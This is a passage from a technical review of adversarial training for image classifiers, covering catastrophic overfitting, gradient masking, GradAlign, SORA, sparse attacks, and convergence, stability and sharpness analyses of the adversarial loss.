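PGD perturbations also shrank, because the attack no longer needed the whole budget. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) used this shrinkage as a warning sign. The perturbations from a two-step attack were small enough to reveal the collapse, even though the attack fooled the network on only 16% of images.

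In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the FGSM step instead. The accuracy of a collapsed network trained at 8/255 dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was high at 6/255. They call this pattern epsilon overfitting because the network resists only certain perturbation sizes.

### Gradient masking and the choice of attacks

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradients near the data do not lead an attack to them. This problem is broader than catastrophic overfitting and can occur without it, as in the very confident network whose input gradients were almost all zero. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango et al., 2021) cites several studies that found masking after label smoothing, which trains a network on targets that give every class some probability. Those networks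 resisted only a small set of attacks.

Catastrophic overfitting during training produces one form of masking, in which the input gradient is large but its direction is unreliable over a full step. Taking more, smaller steps usually exposes this problem, but extra steps may not help where the gradient is close to zero.

Even so, an attack with only a few steps may not reveal the collapse. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten steps broke the network. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested a collapsed network at a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 11.40% under 10-step PGD, 3.74% under 50-step PGD and 0.08% under AutoAttack.

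Attacks that do not use the network's gradients can find adversarial examples that PGD misses, but they miss some too. Kim and colleagues generated adversarial images on a different network and transferred them to the one being tested. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, used a random search against a network trained to resist changes to a few pixels.

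| Network on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under a gradient-based attack | Accuracy under an attack without its gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step L∞ training, collapsed | 0.1% | 80.8% |
| 20-step sparse training | 75.3% | 36.2% |

Testing with only one kind of attack would have made one of these networks look far more robust than it is. Each attack's result is only an upper bound on robustness, so the lowest result is the most informative.

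### Gradient alignment and GradAlign

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the input gradient is constant throughout the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured gradient alignment, the average value of

cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

where η is a random perturbation within the L∞ budget. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear and near zero if the gradients are almost perpendicular. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

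They also produced a collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies small amounts of noise. Few of its ReLU units were active on the original image, but nearly half were active on the noisy one. If 4% of equally weighted units are active on the original image and an independent half are active on the noisy one, the filter's cosine is √(0.04 × 0.5) = 0.14. Setting the filter to zero raised the network's alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, so the filter caused most of the nonlinearity in this case. They could not identify which filters were responsible in deep networks.

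FGSM training works at first because alignment starts high. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that alignment is at least 0.5 in a randomly initialized single-layer network with very many filters and image patches. In their ResNet-18, alignment started at 0.85.

Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter found that starting FGSM from a random point helps prevent collapse, and suggested that more varied perturbations were the reason. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner of the L∞ box, which removes the variety in size. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They attribute the random start's benefit to shorter perturbations, over which a linear estimate is more accurate. At a budget of 8/255, the recommended random start gives perturbations about as long as those of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. With early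 stopping, these two methods reached 45.60% and 45.35%, while FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%. The random start only delays collapse, which still occurred at 10/255.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty proportional to 1 minus the gradient alignment. This constrains the direction of the input gradient but not its size. It prevented collapse at budgets up to 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Training took about three times as long as with FGSM because each update must differentiate the input gradients.

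The link between random starts and collapse did not fully hold on ImageNet. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these runs with different random seeds.

### Searching along the step

Kim and colleagues blame the fixed size of the FGSM step, so their method keeps the step's direction but varies its size. It computes the usual step, checks c evenly spaced points along it, and trains on the first point that the network misclassifies. If there is no such point, it uses the full step. In the curved example above, checking three points is enough, because the network misclassifies the point at k = 1/3, where the margin is −0.33. The checks need only forward passes, which take less computation than gradients.

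The method picks the smallest perturbation that causes an error, rather than the one with the highest loss. If the network already misclassifies the starting point, the method perturbs it no further. Average perturbation size therefore grows during training, and this growth might itself prevent collapse. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving every image the same perturbation budget, increased on the same schedule. Training still collapsed, so preventing collapse depended on choosing the size for each image.

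With three checkpoints, the network had 87.7% clean accuracy, compared with 84.4% for 7-step PGD training. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy under PGD on the training images but only 33.9% on test images, so it still overfit in the ordinary sense, even though it avoided catastrophic overfitting. The next table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from Kim and colleagues' tests and the benchmark results Pan reports.

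| Training | Kim and colleagues | Training time | Pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 39.4% | 11.1 hours | 44.3% |
| GradAlign | 30.9% | 13.6 hours | 48.0% |
| Search along the step | 32.3% | 3.9 hours | 38.3% |
| FGSM with a random start | 0.0% | 3.2 hours | 43.1% |

The search beats GradAlign in one comparison and loses to it by almost ten points in the other. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on validation images, so a run that collapses late can still score well, which explains the 43.1% in the last row. Other training settings also differ, and neither ranking reliably indicates which explanation of the collapse is right.

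### Second-order step sizes in SORA

SORA estimates how far along the step the loss peaks. Let g be the input gradient at the start of a step of size α, g′ the gradient at its end, and p the vector of signs of g. The slope of the loss along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the end. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at a step size of

α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

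In the curved example, the slopes are 1.31 and −0.62, so a quadratic estimate puts the peak at k = 0.68. The true peak is at k = 0.46 because the logistic loss is not quadratic, but the loss at k = 0.68 is still 0.66, far above the 0.049 at the full step.

Ordinary single-step training already computes g for the attack, and g′ requires only extending the parameter update's backward pass to the input. Teymourian and colleagues save more time by using a running average of the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ from earlier batches for the next batch. They replace α in the formula with 0.02 and cap the resulting step at twice the budget. With a budget of 8/255, the cap applies whenever the average ratio is above about 0.68. Each color value then moves by a random amount between zero and that step. The algorithm clips the perturbed image to valid pixel values but doesn't clip the perturbation to the budget, so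 training perturbations can exceed the budget.

The cosine between g and g′, called PertAlign, also gives an early warning. In one run it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time, but computing it requires an additional gradient.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step in almost every batch, so its adaptive rule was hardly active. PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, was a harder test, on which SORA had 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack and the noise-based method N-FGSM had 1.90%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA's advantage was smaller, at 18.56% against 15.52%.

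Teymourian and colleagues argue that too little variety in the perturbations leads to collapse, but their ablation on PathMNIST suggests that the choice of step size matters more. Removing their step-size selection lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation between color values lowered it only to 45.35%.

### Sparse attacks

An L0 budget limits how many pixels an attack may change, but each of those pixels can take any valid value. Single-step training collapses here too, but for a different reason, which is that the attack chooses the wrong pixels. Zhong and colleagues took a network trained with a budget of 20 pixels and scaled its single-step perturbations down toward the clean images. This did not change which pixels were perturbed, and accuracy never fell below 69.1% at any scale. Under Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of sparse attacks,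 accuracy was 0.0%. Training with GradAlign also ended at 0.0% accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues extend the earlier bound on how much the parameter gradient can change between θ₁ and θ₂. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst perturbations for the two sets of parameters, their bound is

C‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + D‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4K

where the constants C, D and K now describe the score of each class instead of the loss. The middle term can be very large for sparse attacks. Two perturbations may change entirely different pixels, each by the full range from 0 to 1. For the usual CIFAR-10 training budgets, the largest possible distances between two perturbations are:

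| Budget | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| L0, 120 pixels | 720 | 26.8 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 193 | 3.5 |
| L1, 24 | 48 | 6.9 |
| L2, 0.5 | 55 | 1.0 |

The paper gives L1 distances of 24 for the L1 budget and 1 for the L2 budget. Both figures are too small, but the sparse (L0) budget still allows by far the largest L1 distance. This advantage depends on the norm, since the L0, L1 and L2 budgets all allow an L∞ distance of 1.

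The term 4K gives little information about the attack. It comes from bounding averages of the class-score gradients by their largest possible size, and it remains even if the parameters and perturbations are identical and the gradient does not change. Like the earlier bound, this one allows large jumps but does not prove that they occur.

The measured loss was rougher in the parameters for sparse attacks than for the other three types. Its largest Hessian eigenvalues were higher, even when the sparse attack could change only one pixel. Replacing a single-step attack with a multi-step one changed the parameter gradient by 15.8 on average for sparse attacks, compared with less than 0.001 for the others. But only the network trained on sparse attacks had suffered catastrophic overfitting, which may have caused part of the roughness.

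To smooth the loss, Zhong and colleagues mix the clean loss with the adversarial loss, which reduces the last two terms of the bound, and replace fixed labels with soft ones, which can lower the Lipschitz constant of the loss itself. Their final method uses TRADES, soft labels averaged from the network's past predictions, and added noise. The table shows accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels after single-step training on CIFAR-10.

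| Training loss | Alone | With averaged labels and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | 0.0% | 43.8% |
| Clean and adversarial loss mixed | 2.6% | 39.2% |
| TRADES, attack on cross-entropy | 31.0% | 63.0% |
| TRADES, attack on its own penalty | 55.4% | 62.6% |

The best result was 2.5 points below that of 20-step TRADES with the same additions, but training took 50 minutes instead of more than five hours. The gap was 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.4 on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photos.

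The smoothness theorems do not explain which changes work. The theorem on soft labels covers ordinary label smoothing, which still gave 0.0%. Mixing in the clean loss reduces the bound on gradient changes but did not prevent the collapse on its own.

### Where the explanations disagree

Some collapses occur without distortion along the attack direction, as the sparse case shows. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that training with another single-step L∞ attack also collapsed, but left a completely different decision boundary from FGSM's. Some images are also more likely than others to trigger collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) sorted CIFAR-10 images into groups by input gradient size and found that, as the step size increased, training on the groups with large gradients collapsed first.

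Zhao and colleagues propose that the network learns to predict the label from the perturbation itself, much as a network with a backdoor responds to a hidden trigger. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. This would explain why a collapsed network in Kim and colleagues' tests had 95.1% accuracy on FGSM images but only 84.5% on clean ones. But overshooting along a curved loss could produce the same result. Zhao and colleagues also found that the main patterns in the perturbations overlapped across classes after the collapse, so any class-specific trigger must be a small part of them. In their experiments, they prevented the collapse by discouraging perturbations from resembling the average for their class, which supports their account.

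Pan disputes that the collapse lowers the training loss at all. Pan kept a running average of past weights, which stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the FGSM training loss varied by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed weights, while PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its initial value. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that the training loss barely constrains.

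The 7.5% figure may make the loss look flatter than it is. Pan's training setup uses label smoothing of 0.4. With ten classes, the usual form of this loss cannot go below 1.44, and a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change could be an eighth to a fifth of the range between these two values. The line also starts from averaged weights, so it does not show whether the loss fell between the weights just before and just after the collapse.

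Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images drops by more than 8 points. The reset prevented collapse in all four runs of a single-step method that had collapsed in two of four without it. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, about the same as multi-step training with weight averaging. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which would be expected if the FGSM loss does favor the collapsed network.

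## What does the loss of smoothness cost in convergence and generalization?

Even when the attack is exact and the loss is convex, corners in the adversarial loss weaken guarantees about how fast gradient descent lowers the training loss and how much the trained model depends on individual training examples. A bound on that dependence limits how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data.

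### Step sizes with and without smoothness

Let g be the parameter gradient at w, and suppose the loss is smooth with constant C. A gradient step of size η then satisfies

L(w − ηg) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − ηC/2)‖g‖²

At the start of a gradient step, the loss falls at a rate of ‖g‖² per unit of step size, and smoothness limits how quickly that rate can change during the step. If the step size η is below 2/C, the step must lower the loss.

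If the gradient can also jump by up to J, as it can in the adversarial loss with J = 2εD, the right-hand side gains a term ηJ‖g‖. The inequality then guarantees a decrease only when ‖g‖ exceeds J/(1 − ηC/2). Reducing the step size η lowers this threshold toward J but never below it.

Convex losses still allow a weaker guarantee. At a corner, the update can use any subgradient. The step may raise the loss, but convexity limits how far it can move w from a minimizer w*. If no subgradient is longer than K, then

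‖w_next − w*‖² ≤ ‖w − w*‖² − 2η(L(w) − L(w*)) + η²K²

Summing over T steps from a starting distance R bounds the average excess loss by R²/(2ηT) + ηK²/2. For example, gradient descent on |w| from w = 1 with η = 0.3 ends up alternating between 0.1 and −0.2. The loss then averages 0.15, which equals the bound's second term, and more steps do not reduce it.

The best fixed step size for T steps is R/(K√T), which gives an average excess loss of at most RK/√T. For smooth convex losses, the excess loss of gradient descent shrinks at a rate of 1/T. With all constants equal to 1, reaching an excess loss of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps at the slower rate and 100 at the faster one.

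### Logistic regression under L2 attacks

Charles and colleagues proved that adversarial logistic regression mostly escapes the slower rate when the attack is L2 and the data are robustly separable. The loss then has only one corner, at w = 0, and the first step leaves it. They assume inputs of length at most 1, a largest possible L2 margin γ and a budget ε below γ. After a first step of size 1, all later steps must be at most

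1 / (2ε/(γ − ε) + (1 + ε)²)

The denominator is a smoothness constant whose first term accounts for changes in the direction of the worst-case perturbation. With γ = 0.5, the limit falls from 0.28 to 0.010 as the perturbation budget rises from 0.25 to 0.49.

With a constant step size, the adversarial loss then falls at a rate of ln²(t)/t, but the constants in the bound also matter. With γ = 0.5, ε = 0.25 and the largest permitted step, the bound is 0.48 after 10,000 steps and 0.076 after 100,000. For comparison, a model with all weights at zero has a loss of 0.693.

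Charles and colleagues also compared how quickly ordinary and adversarial training reach a given margin. Their example has one input, (1, 0), labeled +1, and training starts from the poor weights (0, c). They state that ordinary gradient descent with η = 1 needs at least exp(c/(1 − ε)) steps to classify the input correctly under every L2 attack of size ε. This bound is too high, since it gives 22,026 steps for c = 5 and ε = 0.5, when 19 are enough. The correct exponent is about cε/√(1 − ε²), so the number of steps still grows exponentially with c. Adversarial training with the same step size takes 4 steps because it also shrinks the useless second weight, so a corner in the loss need not make training slower overall.

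The gradient updates are essential to this result. Charles and colleagues considered a procedure that collects adversarial examples and, in each round, picks any linear classifier that fits all of them. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach a given margin grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### The classifier that training approaches

On robustly separable data the weights grow forever, so the useful question is which direction they approach. Li and colleagues studied this implicit bias of adversarial training. The limit is the robust max-margin direction, the unit vector w that maximizes the smallest value of

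y w·x − ε‖w‖

over the dataset, where ‖w‖ is the dual norm. Under L2 attacks, ‖w‖ is 1 for every unit vector, so the budget does not affect the choice. Under L∞ attacks, the penalty ε‖w‖₁ favors directions with few nonzero weights. For the single example x = (2, 1), labeled +1, the direction is (0.894, 0.447) with no attack, (0.949, 0.316) at ε = 0.5 and (1, 0) for any budget from 1 up to 2.

According to Feng and Paudice, the earlier proof required a step size that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of inputs, and showed that the error in direction falls as 1/√(ln t). Their theorem, for L∞ attacks, allows any constant step size and improves the rate to ln ln t / ln t. The component of the weights perpendicular to the limiting direction grows no faster than ln ln t, while the component along that direction grows at least as fast as ln t.

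They prove that this rate is the best possible using a dataset of two examples, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labeled +1, with an attack budget of 0.25. The attack moves them to (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0.25). The limiting direction of the weights is (1, 0), but the second example keeps increasing the second weight by ever smaller amounts. The first weight grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t, so the error in direction, ignoring constants, is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

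Creases in the loss do not cause this slowness. Both weights stay positive after the first step, so training never crosses a crease, and every later update is the same as in ordinary training on the two attacked inputs.

### Coordinates smaller than the budget

The loss can behave much worse than the direction. Feng and Paudice cite a 2024 result by Wu and colleagues for ordinary logistic regression on separable data. With a large constant step size, the loss may fluctuate at first but then never rises again, and a step size proportional to the number of steps T brings the final loss down to roughly 1/T².

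Feng and Paudice prove that neither property carries over to L∞ adversarial training. For any budget ε below 2 and any T above 64/ε, they construct a dataset on which the adversarial loss after T steps is at least ln(1 + ε/192), whatever the constant step size. If training continues, the loss rises infinitely often.

The dataset is a single example labeled +1. Its first coordinate is 2, and its other q² coordinates are all 1/q, which is smaller than the budget. The attacker can reverse the sign of every small coordinate, so the best weight for each is zero. Training from w = 0 proceeds as follows:

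1. At w = 0, the usual convention for the gradient ignores the attack, so every small weight becomes slightly positive.
2. The attack now changes each small coordinate from 1/q to 1/q − ε, which is negative, and the next update pushes the small weights below zero.
3. The attack reverses and changes each small coordinate to 1/q + ε, so the following update pushes the small weights back up.

A smaller version with q = 10, a budget of 1 and η = 1 shows the effect. The example has 100 small coordinates of 0.1 each.

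| Step | First weight | Each small weight | Robust margin | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.050 | −3.5 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 1.97 | −0.824 | −88.6 | 88.6 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 0.276 | −21.9 | 21.9 |
| 8 | 7.97 | −0.224 | −16.6 | 16.6 |
| 9 | 8.97 | 0.876 | −69.9 | 69.9 |
| 10 | 9.97 | −0.024 | 7.4 | 0.0006 |

The first weight improves at every step, but the small weights together raise the loss by far more than the first weight lowers it. Their upward updates are slightly larger than their downward ones, so they drift by 0.2 every two steps. At step 10 they happen to land close to zero, and the loss drops sharply.

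The theorem rules out such a chance landing by setting q = 4T², which makes the drift too slow to matter within T steps. Even when each small weight is only η/(2q), the q² small weights together lower the robust margin by about 2ηεT², while the first coordinate raises it by at most 4ηT. With a very small step size, the oscillation is harmless, but the first weight cannot grow enough in T steps to bring the loss below the stated bound.

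### A fixed dataset still gives a rate near 1/t

Feng and Paudice also prove that, on any fixed robustly separable dataset, the adversarial loss falls at a rate of 1/t up to logarithmic factors. This is compatible with the lower bound, in which the dataset is chosen after the number of steps T and gets harder as T grows. On a fixed dataset, the loss eventually falls at the 1/t rate, but the constant factor depends on the data.

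The oscillation dies down on a fixed dataset because each update is proportional to the logistic weight s. As the first weight grows, s approaches zero and the jumps of the small weights shrink. In the smaller example, whenever the small weights go from positive to negative and back late in training, the robust margin falls by about 16ηs over the two steps. At a loss of 0.001 and η = 1, the margin falls by 0.016, which raises the loss by 1.6%. These increases never stop, but they become negligible.

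The lower bound also requires 16T⁴ + 1 inputs. At a budget of 1, T must be at least 65, so the bound needs at least about 286 million inputs. The guaranteed loss at that budget is only 0.0052, although it is much higher with large step sizes.

Large gradients add to the difficulty caused by corners in this construction. The clean input has length √5 for every T, but an L∞ attack can move it by an L2 distance of ε times the square root of the number of input coordinates. The adversarial example therefore has a length of about 4εT², as do the gradients when the loss is high. The RK/√T guarantee still holds but becomes useless because K grows faster than √T. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the same L2 distance is at most 1.74. The theorem shows that no convergence rate for the loss can hold for all datasets with the same robust margin, but it does not predict a persistently high loss in image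 classification. It also applies only to plain gradient descent with a constant step, not to methods such as the reformulation by Ribeiro and colleagues, which removes the corners from the objective.

### Algorithmic stability

A low adversarial loss on the training data is useful only if the loss is also low on new data. Algorithmic stability measures how much a trained model changes when one of its training examples is replaced. If the change is small, a training example has nearly the same loss as it would if the model had not been trained on it, so the loss on new data must be close to the training loss.

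One way to bound the gap between test and training loss is to compare two runs of the same algorithm, with the same random choices, on datasets that differ in one example. If the loss is K-Lipschitz in the parameters, the expected gap is at most K times the expected distance between the two final models.

Suppose first that the loss is smooth and convex, and that each step uses one example. Most steps use an example that both datasets share, and these cannot move the two models farther apart if the step size is at most 2/C. On average, one step in n uses the example that differs, which adds at most 2ηK to the distance. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηKT/n, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

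In adversarial training, the two models can have different worst perturbations even for a shared example. As in the bound by Liu and colleagues, their gradients can then differ by an extra 2εD, however close the models are. This jump can add up to 2ηεD to the distance at every step, not just at one in n. The gap between test and training loss is then at most

2ηKT(εD + K/n)

Xiao and colleagues derived a bound of this form in 2022. They use the term "approximate smoothness" when a gradient can change by a constant plus an amount proportional to distance. The jump term grows with the budget and the training time, and more data does not reduce it. If K = D = 1 and ε = 0.03, the jump term equals the data term at 33 examples and is 1,500 times as large at 50,000 examples.

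Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended the bound to distributed training, in which several computers hold separate data and average their parameters with their neighbors' after each update. The formula stays the same, with n as the total number of examples on all the computers. They combine it with a bound on the optimization error and get a total error of order

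ηT(ε + 1/n) + 1/(ηT) + η

Training longer reduces the middle term but increases the first, which is an argument for stopping early. With all constants equal to 1 and a very small η, the best value of ηT is 1/√(ε + 1/n). For ε = 0.1 and n = 100, this is 3.0, compared with 10 without an attack. Even with unlimited data, the bound cannot fall below 2√ε, which is 0.63 for ε = 0.1.

### How real is the jump term?

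That floor comes from the method of proof. An earlier analysis by Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (2021), gives a bound without it for convex losses. They use a general result on nonsmooth training, which bounds the squared distance between the two models. On a shared example, convexity ensures that the difference between the two gradients never points in a direction that would separate the models to first order. The step can still overshoot, but this adds at most 4η²K² to the squared distance. Up to constant factors, the distance is then at most

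ηK√T + ηKT/n

The first term does not depend on the budget and grows only with the square root of training time. With K = D = 1 and ε = 0.03, it becomes smaller than the jump term after about 1,100 steps, which is fewer than three passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. For long runs on convex losses, therefore, only the looser bound grows in proportion to budget times training time.

Xing and colleagues also show that nonsmoothness can drive the two models further apart. They construct a smooth, convex clean loss and a perturbation budget for which full-batch adversarial training separates the models by a distance of order η√T + ηT/n, up to a cap. Ordinary training on a smooth convex loss has only the second term. The first term, which comes from nonsmoothness, is larger for any run shorter than n² steps, so it dominates in practical runs on such a loss.

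Both the stability and optimization bounds can reach order 1/√n if training on n examples takes n² steps of size n^(−3/2), a choice Xing and colleagues call impractical. For 50,000 examples, that means 2.5 billion steps of size about 0.00000009.

They propose adding random noise to the parameters and the inputs before each attack, so that training rarely lands where the gradient changes abruptly. They prove that this improves stability for linear and logistic regression on Gaussian inputs. In a linear regression with ten inputs, they divided the change in gradient between consecutive steps by the change in parameters. Adding noise reduced the 99.9th percentile of this ratio from 323 to 234, but the average only from 179 to 168. Consecutive steps used different batches of data, so the ratio reflects sampling noise as well as smoothness.

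Inexact attacks add another term to their bound. If the attack's perturbation is within a distance a of the exact one, the distance between the models can grow by an additional amount of order ηDaT. In their simulations, random errors in the attack increased both the test loss and the gap. PGD's errors are not random, however, and PGD can reach different local maxima for two nearly identical models.

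### Bounds that depend on the data

The constants K, C and D must hold for every permitted parameter and input, so these bounds are the same for easy and hard datasets. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) replaces some of the constants with quantities that depend on the data, such as the variance of the gradient across examples and the adversarial loss at the start of training.

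For convex losses, the improvement affects only the terms that already shrink with n. The jump term remains 2ηKεDT, so the new bound is hardly tighter than the 2022 bound where that term dominates.

Wang and colleagues' bound for nonconvex losses covers a single pass through the data with step sizes that decrease as 1/t. The bound is smaller when the loss has low curvature at the starting point. They write that it shrinks as a power of n, the number of training examples, but this holds only without an attack. For a fixed positive attack budget, the powers of n in their formula cancel, so more data does not reduce the bound unless the final adversarial loss approaches zero.

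The nonconvex bound also assumes that the Hessians of the adversarial loss at any two parameter settings differ by at most a constant plus an amount proportional to the distance between the settings. Wang and colleagues state that the adversarial loss inherits this property from the clean loss. Logistic regression under L2 attacks is a counterexample, because the worst perturbation turns as w changes, and the curvature this adds grows without bound near w = 0. The property does hold for the fixed-example Hessian.

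### Do the bounds explain robust overfitting?

In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack peaks and then declines on test data, while it keeps rising on training data. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described it in 2020. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it also occurs with multi-step attacks and develops gradually.

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on four image datasets with L∞ budgets from 0 to 8/255. The gap between training and test performance under attack widened as the budget grew, and was already large at 2/255. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), the gap grew throughout training. Robust test accuracy rose for 100 epochs, then began to fall when the learning rate was first reduced.

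The growth with budget and time matches the direction of the stability bounds, but the bounds do not explain when the decline starts. They depend on training time through the sum of the step sizes. If the learning rate falls to a tenth after 100 epochs, the next 50 epochs add only 5% to that sum. The bound therefore grows most slowly just when overfitting sets in, although it can still hold because it is only an upper bound.

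In Yamada and colleagues' ResNet18 results, doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 nearly doubled the accuracy gap on SVHN but barely changed it on CIFAR-10. The jump term would double if its constants stayed the same, so only the SVHN result is close to this scaling. The comparison is rough because the bounds apply to loss, not accuracy, and the constants may change with the budget.

Experiments by Hosseini and colleagues suggest that similar gaps can arise without gradient jumps. They trained logistic regression on ten computers with ten examples each, using L2 attacks, for which the gradient jumps only at w = 0. The gap still grew with both the budget and the number of steps. Each example had 200 inputs, so a linear model could fit all 100 labels, including the roughly 10% that they had deliberately flipped. Fitting wrong labels can widen the gap in ordinary training too. Their step size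 of 0.03 was also about three times the theorem's limit for inputs of this length. The gap was smaller when all the computers were connected than when none were, although the bound is the same for both.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the training budget at 4/255 and slightly altered the CIFAR-10 training and test images with methods designed to undermine adversarial training. Some of these methods make the labels easier to learn from superficial patterns. Effective alterations narrowed the gap, so the gap depends on properties of the data that the budget and the worst-case constants leave out. This supports their case for including the data, but it tests only the direction of the effect, not the size of the bound.

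The theorems also leave out much of the setting where robust overfitting occurs. The jump-based bounds for long runs assume a convex loss, but the loss of a deep network is not convex. The nonconvex bound of Wang and colleagues covers only one pass through the data. ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumptions even without an attack. The proofs use the exact worst perturbation, and Hosseini and colleagues also assume that it is unique. This assumption makes the adversarial loss differentiable and rules out the ties that cause its gradient to jump.

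## Does adversarial training end in sharper minima, and does flattening them help?

Measurements of sharpness in adversarially trained networks seem to disagree. Liu and colleagues found sharper minima at larger budgets, while Feng and Paudice found that sharpness falls during most of a training run. The two studies used different losses, optimizers and step sizes, and measured sharpness at different times.

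### Sharpness at the end of training

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with L∞ budgets up to 8/255 and estimated the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues of each trained network. They used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until the vector points in the direction of greatest curvature. The eigenvalues rose consistently with the budget. Small networks trained on MNIST showed the same pattern at budgets up to 0.4.

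They also divided the eigenvalues by the average adversarial loss at ten random parameter settings, to account for differences in the scale of the loss. On CIFAR-10 this average was 2.303 without an attack and 2.307 at 8/255. Both are close to log 10, the loss of a model that gives all ten classes equal probability. The division therefore changes the comparison by less than 0.2%, and it does not correct for how well each trained network fits its training data.

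How well a model fits its training data affects sharpness because the curvature of cross-entropy, like that of the logistic loss, shrinks as the model becomes confident. A network trained without attacks fits nearly all its training images confidently, so its Hessian shrinks. In adversarial training at 8/255, many adversarial training images remain near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it, as in the ResNet18 experiments by Yamada and colleagues. Some of the extra sharpness may therefore come from an incomplete fit.

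Liu and colleagues also tested whether a path of low loss connects two independently trained networks. They trained a curve through parameter space between the networks to minimize the average adversarial loss along it. With no attack or a small attack budget, they easily found flat curves. At larger budgets, the loss rose along the curves they found, though flatter curves might exist that are harder to find.

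### Sharpness during training

Earlier research on ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent found that sharpness rises until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then oscillates around that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability. For η = 0.005, 2/η is 400.

Feng and Paudice repeated such experiments with adversarial examples. Sharpness rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend and ended far below 2/η. The adversarial loss began to oscillate at about the same time but kept falling over longer periods. The pattern appeared in a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, under L2 and L∞ attacks, with FGSM and PGD, and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

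Their method recalculates the direction of greatest curvature every 100 steps and reuses it in between. The curvature along an outdated direction can't exceed the true sharpness, so the method may exaggerate short dips, but this error can't explain a decline that continues through many recalculations.

| | Liu and colleagues | Feng and Paudice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Mean squared error |
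| Data | All ten CIFAR-10 classes | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes |
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | Full-batch gradient descent |
| Step size | 0.1, reduced to 0.01 and then 0.001 | Constant |
| L∞ budget | Up to 8/255 | 2/255 to 4/255 |
| Time of measurement | End of training | Throughout training |

The choice of loss could explain much of the disagreement. Squared error has a constant second derivative with respect to the score, so its curvature does not shrink as the fit improves. Sharpness in ordinary training with this loss stays near 2/η, and adversarial training looks flat in comparison. With cross-entropy, an ordinary network flattens as it becomes confident, so an adversarially trained network looks sharp next to it.

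The step size η may also affect sharpness. For plain gradient descent, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the sharpness limit, 2/η, from 20 to 2,000. Momentum and small batches change the exact limit, but smaller steps still allow sharper minima. Feng and Paudice kept the step size constant, so the limit stayed the same during a run.

### A two-parameter model of the decline

Feng and Paudice explain the decline with a regression model that predicts b(a + z) from an input z, where a and b are the parameters. The only training example has input 0 and target 0, and the attacker can move the input by up to ε. Training uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear for larger errors.

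Without an attack, the error is ab, so the loss is zero whenever a or b is zero. Training starts from large, unequal parameters and ends at a = 0 with b still large. The sharpness there is b², slightly below 2/η.

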